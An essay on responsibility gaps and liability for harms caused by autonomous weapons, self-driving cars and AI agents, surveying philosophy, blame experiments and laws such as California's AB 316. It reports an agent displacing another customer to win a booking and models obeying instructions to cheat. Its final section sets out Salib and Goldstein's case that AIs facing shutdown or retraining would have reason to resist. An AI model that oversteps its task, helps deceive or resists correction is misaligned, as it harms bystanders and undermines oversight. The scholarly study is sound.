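### Sparrow and the surrendering soldiers

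Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, chose a case that plainly calls for blame. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the attack would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues as follows:

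1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the officer's orders influenced the machine's choice without determining it.
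4. The machine is not responsible, because only something that can suffer can be punished, and only something that can be punished can be responsible.
5. No other candidate is plausible, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument is about a machine that chooses targets for reasons of its own, which he did not think any weapon did in 2007. Unpredictability alone would not be enough, since he agrees that when artillery shells land in the wrong place, the officer who ordered the firing is responsible for the deaths. He compares such a machine to a child soldier, who makes real choices that a commander does not control but cannot fully understand their moral significance.

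In the second and third steps, Sparrow assumes that if one agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for the act. This is not generally true of people. Someone who hires a killer shares the guilt, even though the killer chose to act. Sparrow could reply that the client wanted the victim dead, whereas the officer wanted a lawful attack. But suppose the officer sends soldiers with a record of killing prisoners to accept a surrender. If they kill again, the officer deserves a great deal of blame, even after hoping that they would behave. Strictly, though, the officer is to blame for sending the soldiers, and the soldiers are to blame for the killings. If machines replace the soldiers, the officer is still to blame for sending them, but nobody is to blame for the killings themselves.

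The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the worry about punishing the machine the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow imagines docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it, but says none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. If it could, armies would have as much reason to grieve for it as for a human soldier, and would lose the main advantage of sending robots to war. But people blame companies and courts fine them, although a company feels nothing, so responsibility may not require suffering. A defender of Sparrow would probably answer that a fine works only because it affects human beings.

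Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible, and argue that someone can be. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Sparrow's wording allows this, since he asks that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". This arrangement would give bereaved families a person to question, and would give a general a strong reason to be cautious before signing. But accepting responsibility does not make someone blameworthy. A minister who resigns over a scandal she could not have known about may act honourably, and few people would conclude that she had done wrong.

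### Control over a risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich challenges the claim that the officer lacks control. He says that a commander controls an outcome if one of her orders would reliably bring it about and it would not happen without that order. Suppose she sends an autonomous aircraft to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She doesn't control whether it bombs a particular truck, because in slightly different conditions the same order would have led it to a different target or to none. But she does control whether anyone in the region is at risk of being bombed. Himmelreich argues that this is enough to support some responsibility for what follows.

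Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, also argues that if you knowingly use dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising procedure, you can be responsible for the harm even though you could neither predict nor control it. Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well does not guarantee that a given lift will, but blame rarely depends on such a guarantee. The risk of hitting someone is why a drunk driver should not be driving, even though he can't predict whether he will.

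In the gym case, Andrew controlled whether the software had access to his account and what he asked it to do. Whether he deserves blame for the risk depends on what he knew or should have known about it. An early user of a new assistant might reasonably have thought the worst outcome was a failed booking. Someone who had read about the incident in August 2026 would have less of an excuse. Himmelreich's reply therefore makes the knowledge condition more important. This is useful in practice because it is easier to establish what a user had read or been told than how much control is enough.

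Holding the user responsible also raises a problem about luck. If a thousand people give their AI agents the same careful instruction and one agent harms a stranger, that agent's user took no greater risk than the other 999. Nyholm describes a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin for automated cars, under which all users would share responsibility through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would pay the victim without singling anyone out, and if all thousand users took reasonable care, there may be nobody who should be singled out.

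### Partner or instrument

Nyholm's main reply is that automated cars and military robots do not act on their own. He agrees that they are agents of a limited kind, since they pursue goals, respond to their surroundings and follow rules. But he imagines an adult who plans a bank robbery and gets a child to hold the gun and do most of the work. The adult is responsible because he started the robbery, is supervising it and would step in if necessary. Nyholm thinks people who use robots are in a similar position, because they set the goals and can stop the machine, or have engineers update it, if they dislike what it does.

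The remaining problem is deciding which people are responsible. Nyholm proposes asking who is supervising the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. In the gym case, Andrew set the goal and could presumably have stopped the software. The company behind the model had shaped its tendencies through training and understood it better than Andrew did. Neither was watching when the software removed the other customer. Nyholm admits that dividing responsibility in such cases is very difficult, and he does not try to settle the question.

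Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, thinks that Nyholm misdescribes the relationship between people and AI systems. Supervising a machine does not make it a partner, and Köhler expects current AI to lack the capacities that acting together requires. He suggests that people use AI systems as instruments, as they use animals. If a shepherd sends his dog to round up a neighbour's sheep, the shepherd is the thief, and it would be odd to call the dog his accomplice. This account is simpler because it explains the shepherd's guilt without attributing a commitment to the dog. The Idaho Supreme Court reasoned similarly about police dogs.

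Both accounts work best when the machine does roughly what its user wanted. If the child in the bank shoots a customer after the adult told him not to fire, the adult is still to blame for giving him a gun. But if a careful parent asks a well-behaved child to post a letter and the child sets fire to the postbox, blaming the parent seems unfair, even though the parent started the errand and the child was acting for the parent. Harm done by an AI agent could be similar if the task was harmless, the user took sensible precautions and the developer tested the system well.

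Nyholm concedes that there could be real responsibility gaps if people lost control of robots they could not stop, but he sets such cases aside. They seemed less likely in 2017 than they do now, after the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Even so, a company that carries on after repeated incidents of that kind is no longer like the parent with the letter.

### Building control into the system

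Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead ask what a system must be like for people to remain responsible for it. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without defining it. Having a person involved is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no real control over the process.

Their first condition, tracking, extends Fischer and Ravizza's idea of responsiveness to reasons from a single mind to a person using a machine. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. If a commander would not attack a building with children inside, a weapon under her control would detect the children and hold its fire, and it would behave differently if the building were empty. Their second condition, tracing, is that it must always be possible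 to trace the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

In the gym case, Andrew wanted a better place, but his attempt to have the other customer restored suggests that he did not want to displace anyone to get it. The software responded only to the first of these reasons. He therefore lacked meaningful control under the tracking condition, even though he had given the instruction. This seems a better description than saying that he controlled the software because he started it, or that he had no control because it chose the steps.

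The theory is more useful for preventing a gap than for closing an existing one. If a system fails both conditions and harms someone, the people who released or used it in that state are the natural candidates for blame, and we again have to ask what they knew. It can also be unclear whose reasons the system should track. Andrew wanted a place in the class, the gym presumably wanted customers to follow its rules, and the other customer wanted to stay third in the queue. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this has to be settled case by case. They also accept that an evil commander could have meaningful control of a weapon, so control does not ensure good conduct.

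### Too little blame, and too much

In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap", the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adjust to new kinds of participant. This view has some merit, because blame already takes different forms, such as demanding an explanation, revising an opinion of someone's character or insisting on an apology. Some of these responses have counterparts for software, such as examining its log, trusting it less or retraining it. But an engineer does much the same with a faulty bridge. If retraining a model counts as holding it responsible, the gap closes mainly because "responsible" has been given a broader meaning.

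Victims may be dissatisfied even if an insurance fund compensates them, because compensation would not remove the desire to punish. Nyholm summarises an argument by John Danaher, who coined the term "retribution gap" for cases in which people want to see a wrongdoer punished but nobody deserves it. A robot is not a fit subject for punishment, and the people behind it may not be guilty enough to deserve it.

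A desire to punish does not prove that someone deserves punishment, but the gap is still an ethical problem because people may satisfy that desire by punishing the wrong target. The court at Savigny punished the sow, whereas a modern court or employer is more likely to punish whichever person was closest to the machine.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator can similarly protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. For example, a clerk might have to approve 400 automated refund decisions an hour. If the software wrongly rejects a claim, the company can point to the clerk's approval, although nobody could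 have read the file in the nine seconds available.

Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible, whereas Elish describes someone getting blame that belongs elsewhere. Both can happen together, because a real gap gives managers who believe there must always be a culprit a motive to create a crumple zone. Sparrow saw this danger when he warned that holding officers responsible for autonomous weapons could mean punishing them for things beyond their control.

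### Experiments on blame

Awad and colleagues (2020) tested how people distribute blame when a human and a machine share the driving. In every scenario of their first study, a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. The 786 participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales.

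When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the backup, whether human or machine. But when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, they blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. A machine main driver received a blame score of 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it behaved identically in both cases. Sharing the task with a person seems to have reduced the blame placed on the machine.

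The difference fell to about 11 points in a fourth study that presented the scenarios as realistic newspaper articles, and to 2.6 points when the researchers repeated the study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards manufacturers and that regulators should perhaps set the standards instead. The 2.6-point difference is rather weak support for that advice. The first two studies used data from 2017, when few people had experience of automated cars.

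Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart tested whether people attribute guilty states of mind to machines. In their 2021 experiment, 347 participants read about an AI system that used a new fertiliser despite a risk of poisoning people. Participants were more willing to call the system reckless, and to blame it, when the description gave it greater cognitive abilities. The results also suggested that people blame the user less when the system is more sophisticated. If this holds for today's AI agents, companies could have an incentive to exaggerate their products' capacity for independent thought.

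Neither experiment can show who is responsible. Awad and colleagues point out that people may blame a machine without thinking it deserves punishment, much as they blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes. Participants also gave similar ratings to the car and its maker, so some may have been thinking of the company when they blamed the car. Even if everyone had meant moral blame, they could have been mistaken. Matthias, following the philosopher Peter Strawson, describes responsible people as those whom others *rightly* resent or praise, and a survey can measure resentment but can't establish whether it is right.

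The car experiments are also only indirect evidence for a moral crumple zone. Participants blamed the human more, as Elish would expect, but the scenarios treated the human's failure to act as a mistake. In a real car, someone who has watched a machine drive safely for two hours may be unable to react in time. Participants' opinions cannot establish whether it is fair to blame that person, because that depends on facts about attention and reaction times.

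### Delegation and dishonesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines what people ask machines to do, whereas the research described so far deals with blame after something has gone wrong. In one experiment, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more money by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

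| How the rolls were reported | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participants themselves | 95% |
| By a machine, following a rule the participant set for each number | About 75% |
| By a machine trained on a set of examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| By a machine whose dial the participant set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the cheating. The percentages are not perfectly comparable, because anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as at least a partial cheat, but the main results held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead. The stakes were at most 60 cents, so the experiments may be a poor guide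 to serious fraud.

The researchers then let 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, both for AI models and for other people. In the die game, they found no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, while about half the human assistants refused, although refusing cost them money. In a similar experiment on declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied less often than in the die game, but still more often than people did. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates may be out of date.

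The models' behaviour also bears on Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsiveness to reasons. A message forbidding false reports reduced cheating most when it came at the end of the user's instructions. It was less effective in the system-level instructions, where developers usually put such rules, and a general reminder about honesty and fairness often made little difference to the newer models. The position of the prohibition would not matter to a person who took dishonesty seriously, so these results suggest that the models responded to moral reasons inconsistently, a little like the four-year-old.

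Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where group members must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an earlier study in which people who let others divide money for them tended to choose whoever would give the least away. People therefore use human delegates, too, to avoid uncomfortable choices. The effect of delegation probably depends on the task and on how people give their instructions.

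The people who chose dishonest examples for the machine did not create a responsibility gap. They knew that higher reports would earn them more, and when researchers asked a separate group to predict what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, the most common predictions were correct. The participants could not foresee every number the machine would report, but they knew what kind of result they were asking for. Much the same is true of a user who tells an AI agent to get a place in a full class by any means necessary and then avoids reading the log.

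## Liability rules and legal personhood

A legislature can decide who must pay for a harm even if nobody deserves blame for it. Lawmakers have had to do this for driving sooner than for most other activities because traffic law places nearly all its duties on the driver, and some cars no longer have a human driver.

### Software as the driver

In 2015 Google was planning a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal safety standards defined the driver as the person sitting immediately behind the steering controls, so Google asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how the standards applied to such a car. Google suggested that the agency could ignore the word "driver", apply it to the car's software, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position even though its occupant could not drive.

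In its reply, NHTSA (2016) accepted that the software was the driver in this design. Since no occupant could drive the car, the agency identified the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". This is an unusually pure control test, because the agency did not ask whether the software had a mind or disqualify it for not being human.

The Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016) reported that officials were ready to call the computer the driver, but this did not make the car legal. One standard required brakes operated by a foot control, which software cannot press. Another required warning lights that the driver could see. NHTSA agreed that the software only had to be able to detect them, but the agency had no way to test whether it could. Google would need an exemption or a change in the rules. The manufacturer also kept the legal duty to certify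 the car, and the software had no duties of its own.

Traffic police need someone with legal duties to ticket. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The company must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit, but the notice is not a fine.

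A fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large company, though not imposing one may look lenient, since a human driver would have had to pay for the same turn. Every car in the company's fleet may make the same mistake at the same junction, and a regulator that sees the reports can press the company to correct them all. How well this works depends on the regulator's willingness to act.

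### The person in the seat

Many self-driving cars will still carry someone who can take over, whom the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the user-in-charge. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the user-in-charge commits no offence for the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. Instead, a company called the "authorised self-driving entity" answers to the regulator and can be fined or lose its authorisation. The Act requires safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

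Despite the immunity, the user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insuring the car. If the car issues a transition demand, a signal to take over within a set time, a user-in-charge who ignores it loses the immunity when the time runs out. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes a car's insurer pay people injured in a crash if the car was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist therefore does not have to find out whether a sensor, a map or a software update caused the crash. The companies, which have more money and expertise, can argue about that later.

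The outcome can be very different when a human is supposed to be watching, as the criminal case against Rafaela Vasquez shows. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Vasquez, who was behind the wheel, had been looking at her phone. Federal accident investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

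Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' probation. Her case partly resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, because only she was convicted, although the investigators named Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. But they named her inattention as the probable cause, and unlike a clerk with nine seconds for each refund, she could have done her job by looking at the road.

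The British immunity would not have helped her. Under the 2024 Act, a car is not travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, which Uber employed her to do. The immunity also does not cover people who use the driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars today.

### A jury divides the fault

In a civil case, a jury can divide fault between the driver and the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while he bent to look for a phone he had dropped. It killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

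In August 2025 a Miami jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on the driver, McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The claims were about how Tesla had designed Autopilot and warned drivers about its limits, so the jury did not have to decide whether Autopilot had chosen anything.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes how far companies must go to make their products foolproof as an old question. It also cites a 2016 Tesla commercial which said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Such advertising weakens the defence that drivers knew they had to pay attention, because it tells customers that the car drives itself.

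Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is not a strong argument by itself, because punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, and a company can behave very badly even when someone else contributed more to a crash. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, would defeat the award if the appeals court accepted it.

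According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that cap to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $129 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, though the bill's sponsor can reintroduce it, according to Electrek.

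Another crash, in Katy, Texas, shows how much may depend on a car's records. A Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, and her family sued both Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators then found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Under a simple control test, that would make the driver responsible for the speed. The finding may not end the case against Tesla, because McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, and the Miami jury still assigned Tesla a third of the blame.

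### The defence that California removed

The rules on driving apply to one kind of machine, but California has passed a much more general law, AB 316. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant in a civil case who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

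AB 316 still leaves a defendant several defenses. Suppose a property company's AI agent mistakenly emails tenants that their building is about to close, and one of them pays for a removal van. The company cannot argue in its defense that the agent sent the message on its own. The tenant still has to prove a claim, for example that the company was careless in giving the agent access to the mailing list. The company can reply that its conduct did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen such a message, or that the software's developer was more at fault.

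These exceptions address an objection that two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, raised while the bill was before the legislature. The groups feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even if relevant to foreseeability or another party's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) states that the bill had no such effect. Lawmakers nevertheless amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify its impact on "certain defenses and evidence", according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

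The amendment bars the old defence that "the AI did it by itself", but a developer may still argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. This argument is harder to win, because the developer has to show that a reasonable company would not have expected this kind of harm. Showing that the software determined the details is not enough. Someone who lets an AI agent delete files can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones, without knowing which.

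The ban probably matters most for causation. Courts sometimes hold that another person's free and deliberate act breaks the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm. If a shop leaves a door unlocked and a burglar comes in and starts a fire, the shop may not have to pay for the damage to the building next door. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, reads AB 316 as rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy can break the chain as the burglar's act can.

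AB 316 prevents defendants from shifting liability to an AI, but it is uncertain how many would have tried. The committee knew of no one who had used the defence successfully. Its only example of an attempt was the Air Canada chatbot case, and it wrongly attributed the tribunal's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, conceded that it would not make cases any easier to prove. The bill also leaves the courts to decide who is liable.

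### Employers and manufacturers

Extending vicarious liability from employees to AI systems would be one way to fill that gap. Baker McKenzie thinks the principles behind vicarious liability suggest that companies should be held accountable for their AI agents. Because the rule requires a person who committed the wrong, a legislature would have to tell courts to judge the software's conduct as if a human had done it.

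S 358, a bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025, would have made developers liable to people outside the transaction for anything an AI system did that would count as negligence or a deliberate wrong if a human adult had done it. The injured person would not have had to find a mistake in the code or the model's training. For example, someone whose website an AI agent had deliberately disabled could have based a claim on the fact that a person who did the same would have to pay.

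The comparison with a human works less well when AI makes mistakes that people would not. Suppose a self-driving car has a tenth as many crashes as human drivers, but occasionally brakes for a shadow and causes a collision. A reasonable person would not have braked, so the car would fail the test, although it is much safer overall. That result is defensible, because the company has far fewer crashes to pay for and the injured person was not at fault. But it brings the rule close to strict liability for some errors, even though the rule is worded as a negligence test.

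Product liability law instead focuses on the product. In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It states that software, including AI, is a product. The manufacturer is liable if the product was defective and caused the damage, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts judge this, they must consider how being able to learn after release affects the product.

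The directive also tries to help injured people who cannot tell how a complex product works. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may have to show only that a defect was likely. A company is usually not liable for defects that appeared after it sold the product, unless they came from software updates under its control.

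Under these rules, a court can order compensation without finding that anyone made a decision, but only for some kinds of damage. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for things used only for work. Only individuals can claim compensation. If an AI agent corrupted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim against the developer. The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list would have no claim, and neither would a company like Hugging Face.

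American courts may reach similar results without a special law, but they will more often require proof of carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing. Anat Lior of Drexel University added that courts need not always understand how a system works. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Fault is harder to infer for an AI agent, because few of its tasks have rules as clear as the one against running a red light.

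### Bills that would name the developer

Several American proposals would make liability claims easier for people who have been harmed. The most ambitious is the SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress, one of them a Republican, outlined on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a set of safety requirements for the most advanced models, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also hold developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties".

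The word "unintended" matters because prosecutors struggled with the break-ins of July 2026, since no one had intended them. The draft would make lack of intent part of the description of the claim, so it would not be an obstacle. The same description would exclude users, so someone whose own AI agent emptied their bank account would have to rely on other law.

Congress has not passed the draft, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given the pace of AI development.

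Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has drafted a narrower proposal, the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026) in Semafor's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would create a federal product liability framework for AI. According to the bill's findings, reproduced on congress.wiki, unpredictable liability endangers both public safety and small businesses.

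The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would make frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, strictly liable. It would also void any contract that forces someone else to cover a frontier developer's losses. Without that rule, a developer held strictly liable could recover the money from its business customers under its terms of service. The bill would stop developers from using arbitration clauses or waivers to keep people out of court.

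Other lawmakers want to protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield them from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes a federal bill that would also protect developers in exchange for disclosure. Congress did not pass the federal bill in time for its planned start in December 2025.

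Strict liability is attractive for AI agents because it places the cost on the company that can most easily change the model. A bystander can do nothing to reduce the risk and may never discover what went wrong. The strongest objection is that developers do not control everything. If a hospital removes the safeguards from an open model and connects it to drug pumps, making the developer pay for the harm would do little to improve the hospital's conduct. Axios raises a similar problem about a business that builds its agent on an open model in someone else's data centre. The law could hold the developer strictly liable and let it recover the money from a business that misused the model, but that right is of little use if the business has no money.

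The Illinois approach has a different weakness. A published protocol shows that a company has a plan, but the company might have followed it badly. Negligence is a less serious fault than intent or recklessness, so the bill would protect a careless company as long as it had published the required documents.

### Risky agents without intentions

These proposals have a common theoretical defence. In "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that many legal rules depend on intent, and they assume that present AI systems do not have intentions in the way people do. A company that replaced employees with software could therefore avoid liability under those rules for the same conduct.

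Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs act on behalf of the people and companies who design and use them, who are the real parties. They say the law should hold the programs to objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone was thinking. Courts can already require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that someone intended the foreseeable consequences of an act. In practice, this means requiring the people behind a program to reduce the risks it creates.

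An objective rule would have simplified some of the contract cases. In *Bockhorst*, the court had to combine a claims department's knowledge with a computer's output to find that an insurer had intentionally given up its rights. Under an objective rule, it could have asked how a reasonable customer would have understood the notice. Courts would also not need a theory of artificial minds. Ayres and Balkin assume that AI lacks intentions, but a court could apply the same standards to a system that had them, just as it applies the duty of reasonable care to human drivers.

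Their argument is less convincing where the intent requirement protects people for good reason. In the United States, a politician who sues a newspaper over a false report must show that the newspaper knew the report was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The rule exists so that newspapers are not afraid to publish. If an objective standard of care replaced it whenever a newspaper used AI, the newspaper could be liable for an honest mistake in an AI-written sentence but not for the same mistake by a reporter. This difference might be sensible if AI is more likely than reporters to invent facts, but it needs a separate argument.

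Criminal punishment raises a similar problem. Sending an engineer to prison on a presumed intention is harder to justify than making a company pay for a break-in it should have foreseen, because the point of requiring a guilty mind is to avoid punishing people who did not have one.

### Companies, ships and electronic persons

All these rules place liability on a person or company behind the AI. The alternative is to make the AI itself a legal person, as a company is. Lawmakers have already given this status to other things without minds. New Zealand's Whanganui River has been a legal person since 2017, and two human representatives speak for it.

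In an older comparison, maritime law often lets someone with a claim arising from a collision or an unpaid bill sue the ship itself and have it arrested in port, which is useful if the owner is far away. In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a ship whose captain had attacked other vessels, even though the owners had known nothing about it. The court treated the ship as the offender but returned the owners' cargo, which had not been used in the attacks.

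The argument from these cases can be put in three steps:

1. Legal personality is a device that lawmakers grant when it is useful, and it does not require a mind or a body.
2. It would be useful to have an AI system that could hold money or insurance and pay for the harm it caused.
3. Lawmakers may therefore grant legal personality to AI systems.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The following year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. In 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality, and the Commission never proposed it.

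The first step of the argument seems right, but the comparison with companies is weaker than it looks. A company makes decisions through human directors whom a court can question or disqualify, and a river also has human representatives. An AI system with the same status might have no such person. The ship is a better comparison in this respect, since it needs no mind and nobody expects it to explain itself. But a ship is valuable and an injured person can have it sold, whereas a copy of an AI model may be worth nothing to a buyer who can download another.

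### A shield for the people behind it

The second step has attracted the most influential criticism. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, in "Of, For, and By the People" (2017), treat legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can divide as they like. They agree that a legislature could give some of them to a machine, but object that people would use the machine to avoid their own obligations. If the AI must pay, its maker does not have to, and the AI may have no money.

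The collapse of the International Tin Council shows how legal personhood can shield an entity's creators from liability. A group of governments had set up the Council to stabilise the price of tin, and it collapsed in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. The English courts held that its creditors could not recover the money from those governments because the Council was a separate legal person. A developer could deliberately avoid liability in the same way by releasing a risky AI agent as a legal person with no assets.

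A defender of electronic persons could reply that ordinary companies, which the law still allows, create the same danger. Courts can occasionally make shareholders pay if they have abused a company's separate status, and some businesses must carry insurance. A legislature could similarly refuse to register an AI system without enough financial backing.

Requiring the owner to insure the AI makes personhood safer but also less useful. The injured person can claim on the owner's policy, so calling the AI a person adds nothing. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer already pays for injuries caused by insured self-driving cars, and the cars remain property.

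Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also doubt that the law could hold an AI person to its duties. A fine deters a human being who wants the money for something else, and it deters a company because its managers and shareholders want the money. Whether a fine would deter software depends on how the developers built the software. If they trained it to avoid fines, it might respond more reliably than people do, but the developers would then be providing the deterrence that the law was supposed to provide.

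### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend legal rights for AI on different grounds. In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), they consider future systems that are as capable as people and have goals that conflict with human ones. Current law would treat such a system as property that its owners could switch off or retrain at any time, so it would have little to lose by resisting. Humans who expected resistance would have a reason to act first, and the AI would know it. Each side would do best by attacking, whatever the other did, although both would be better off at peace.

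Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could change it by giving AI systems the private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. An AI that could sell its work and keep what it earned would gain from trading with people, and would lose all future gains if it attacked them. They think a promise to treat AI systems well would not be enough, because an AI would have no good reason to believe it. A contract is more credible, since each exchange can be small and either side can stop trading if the other cheats.

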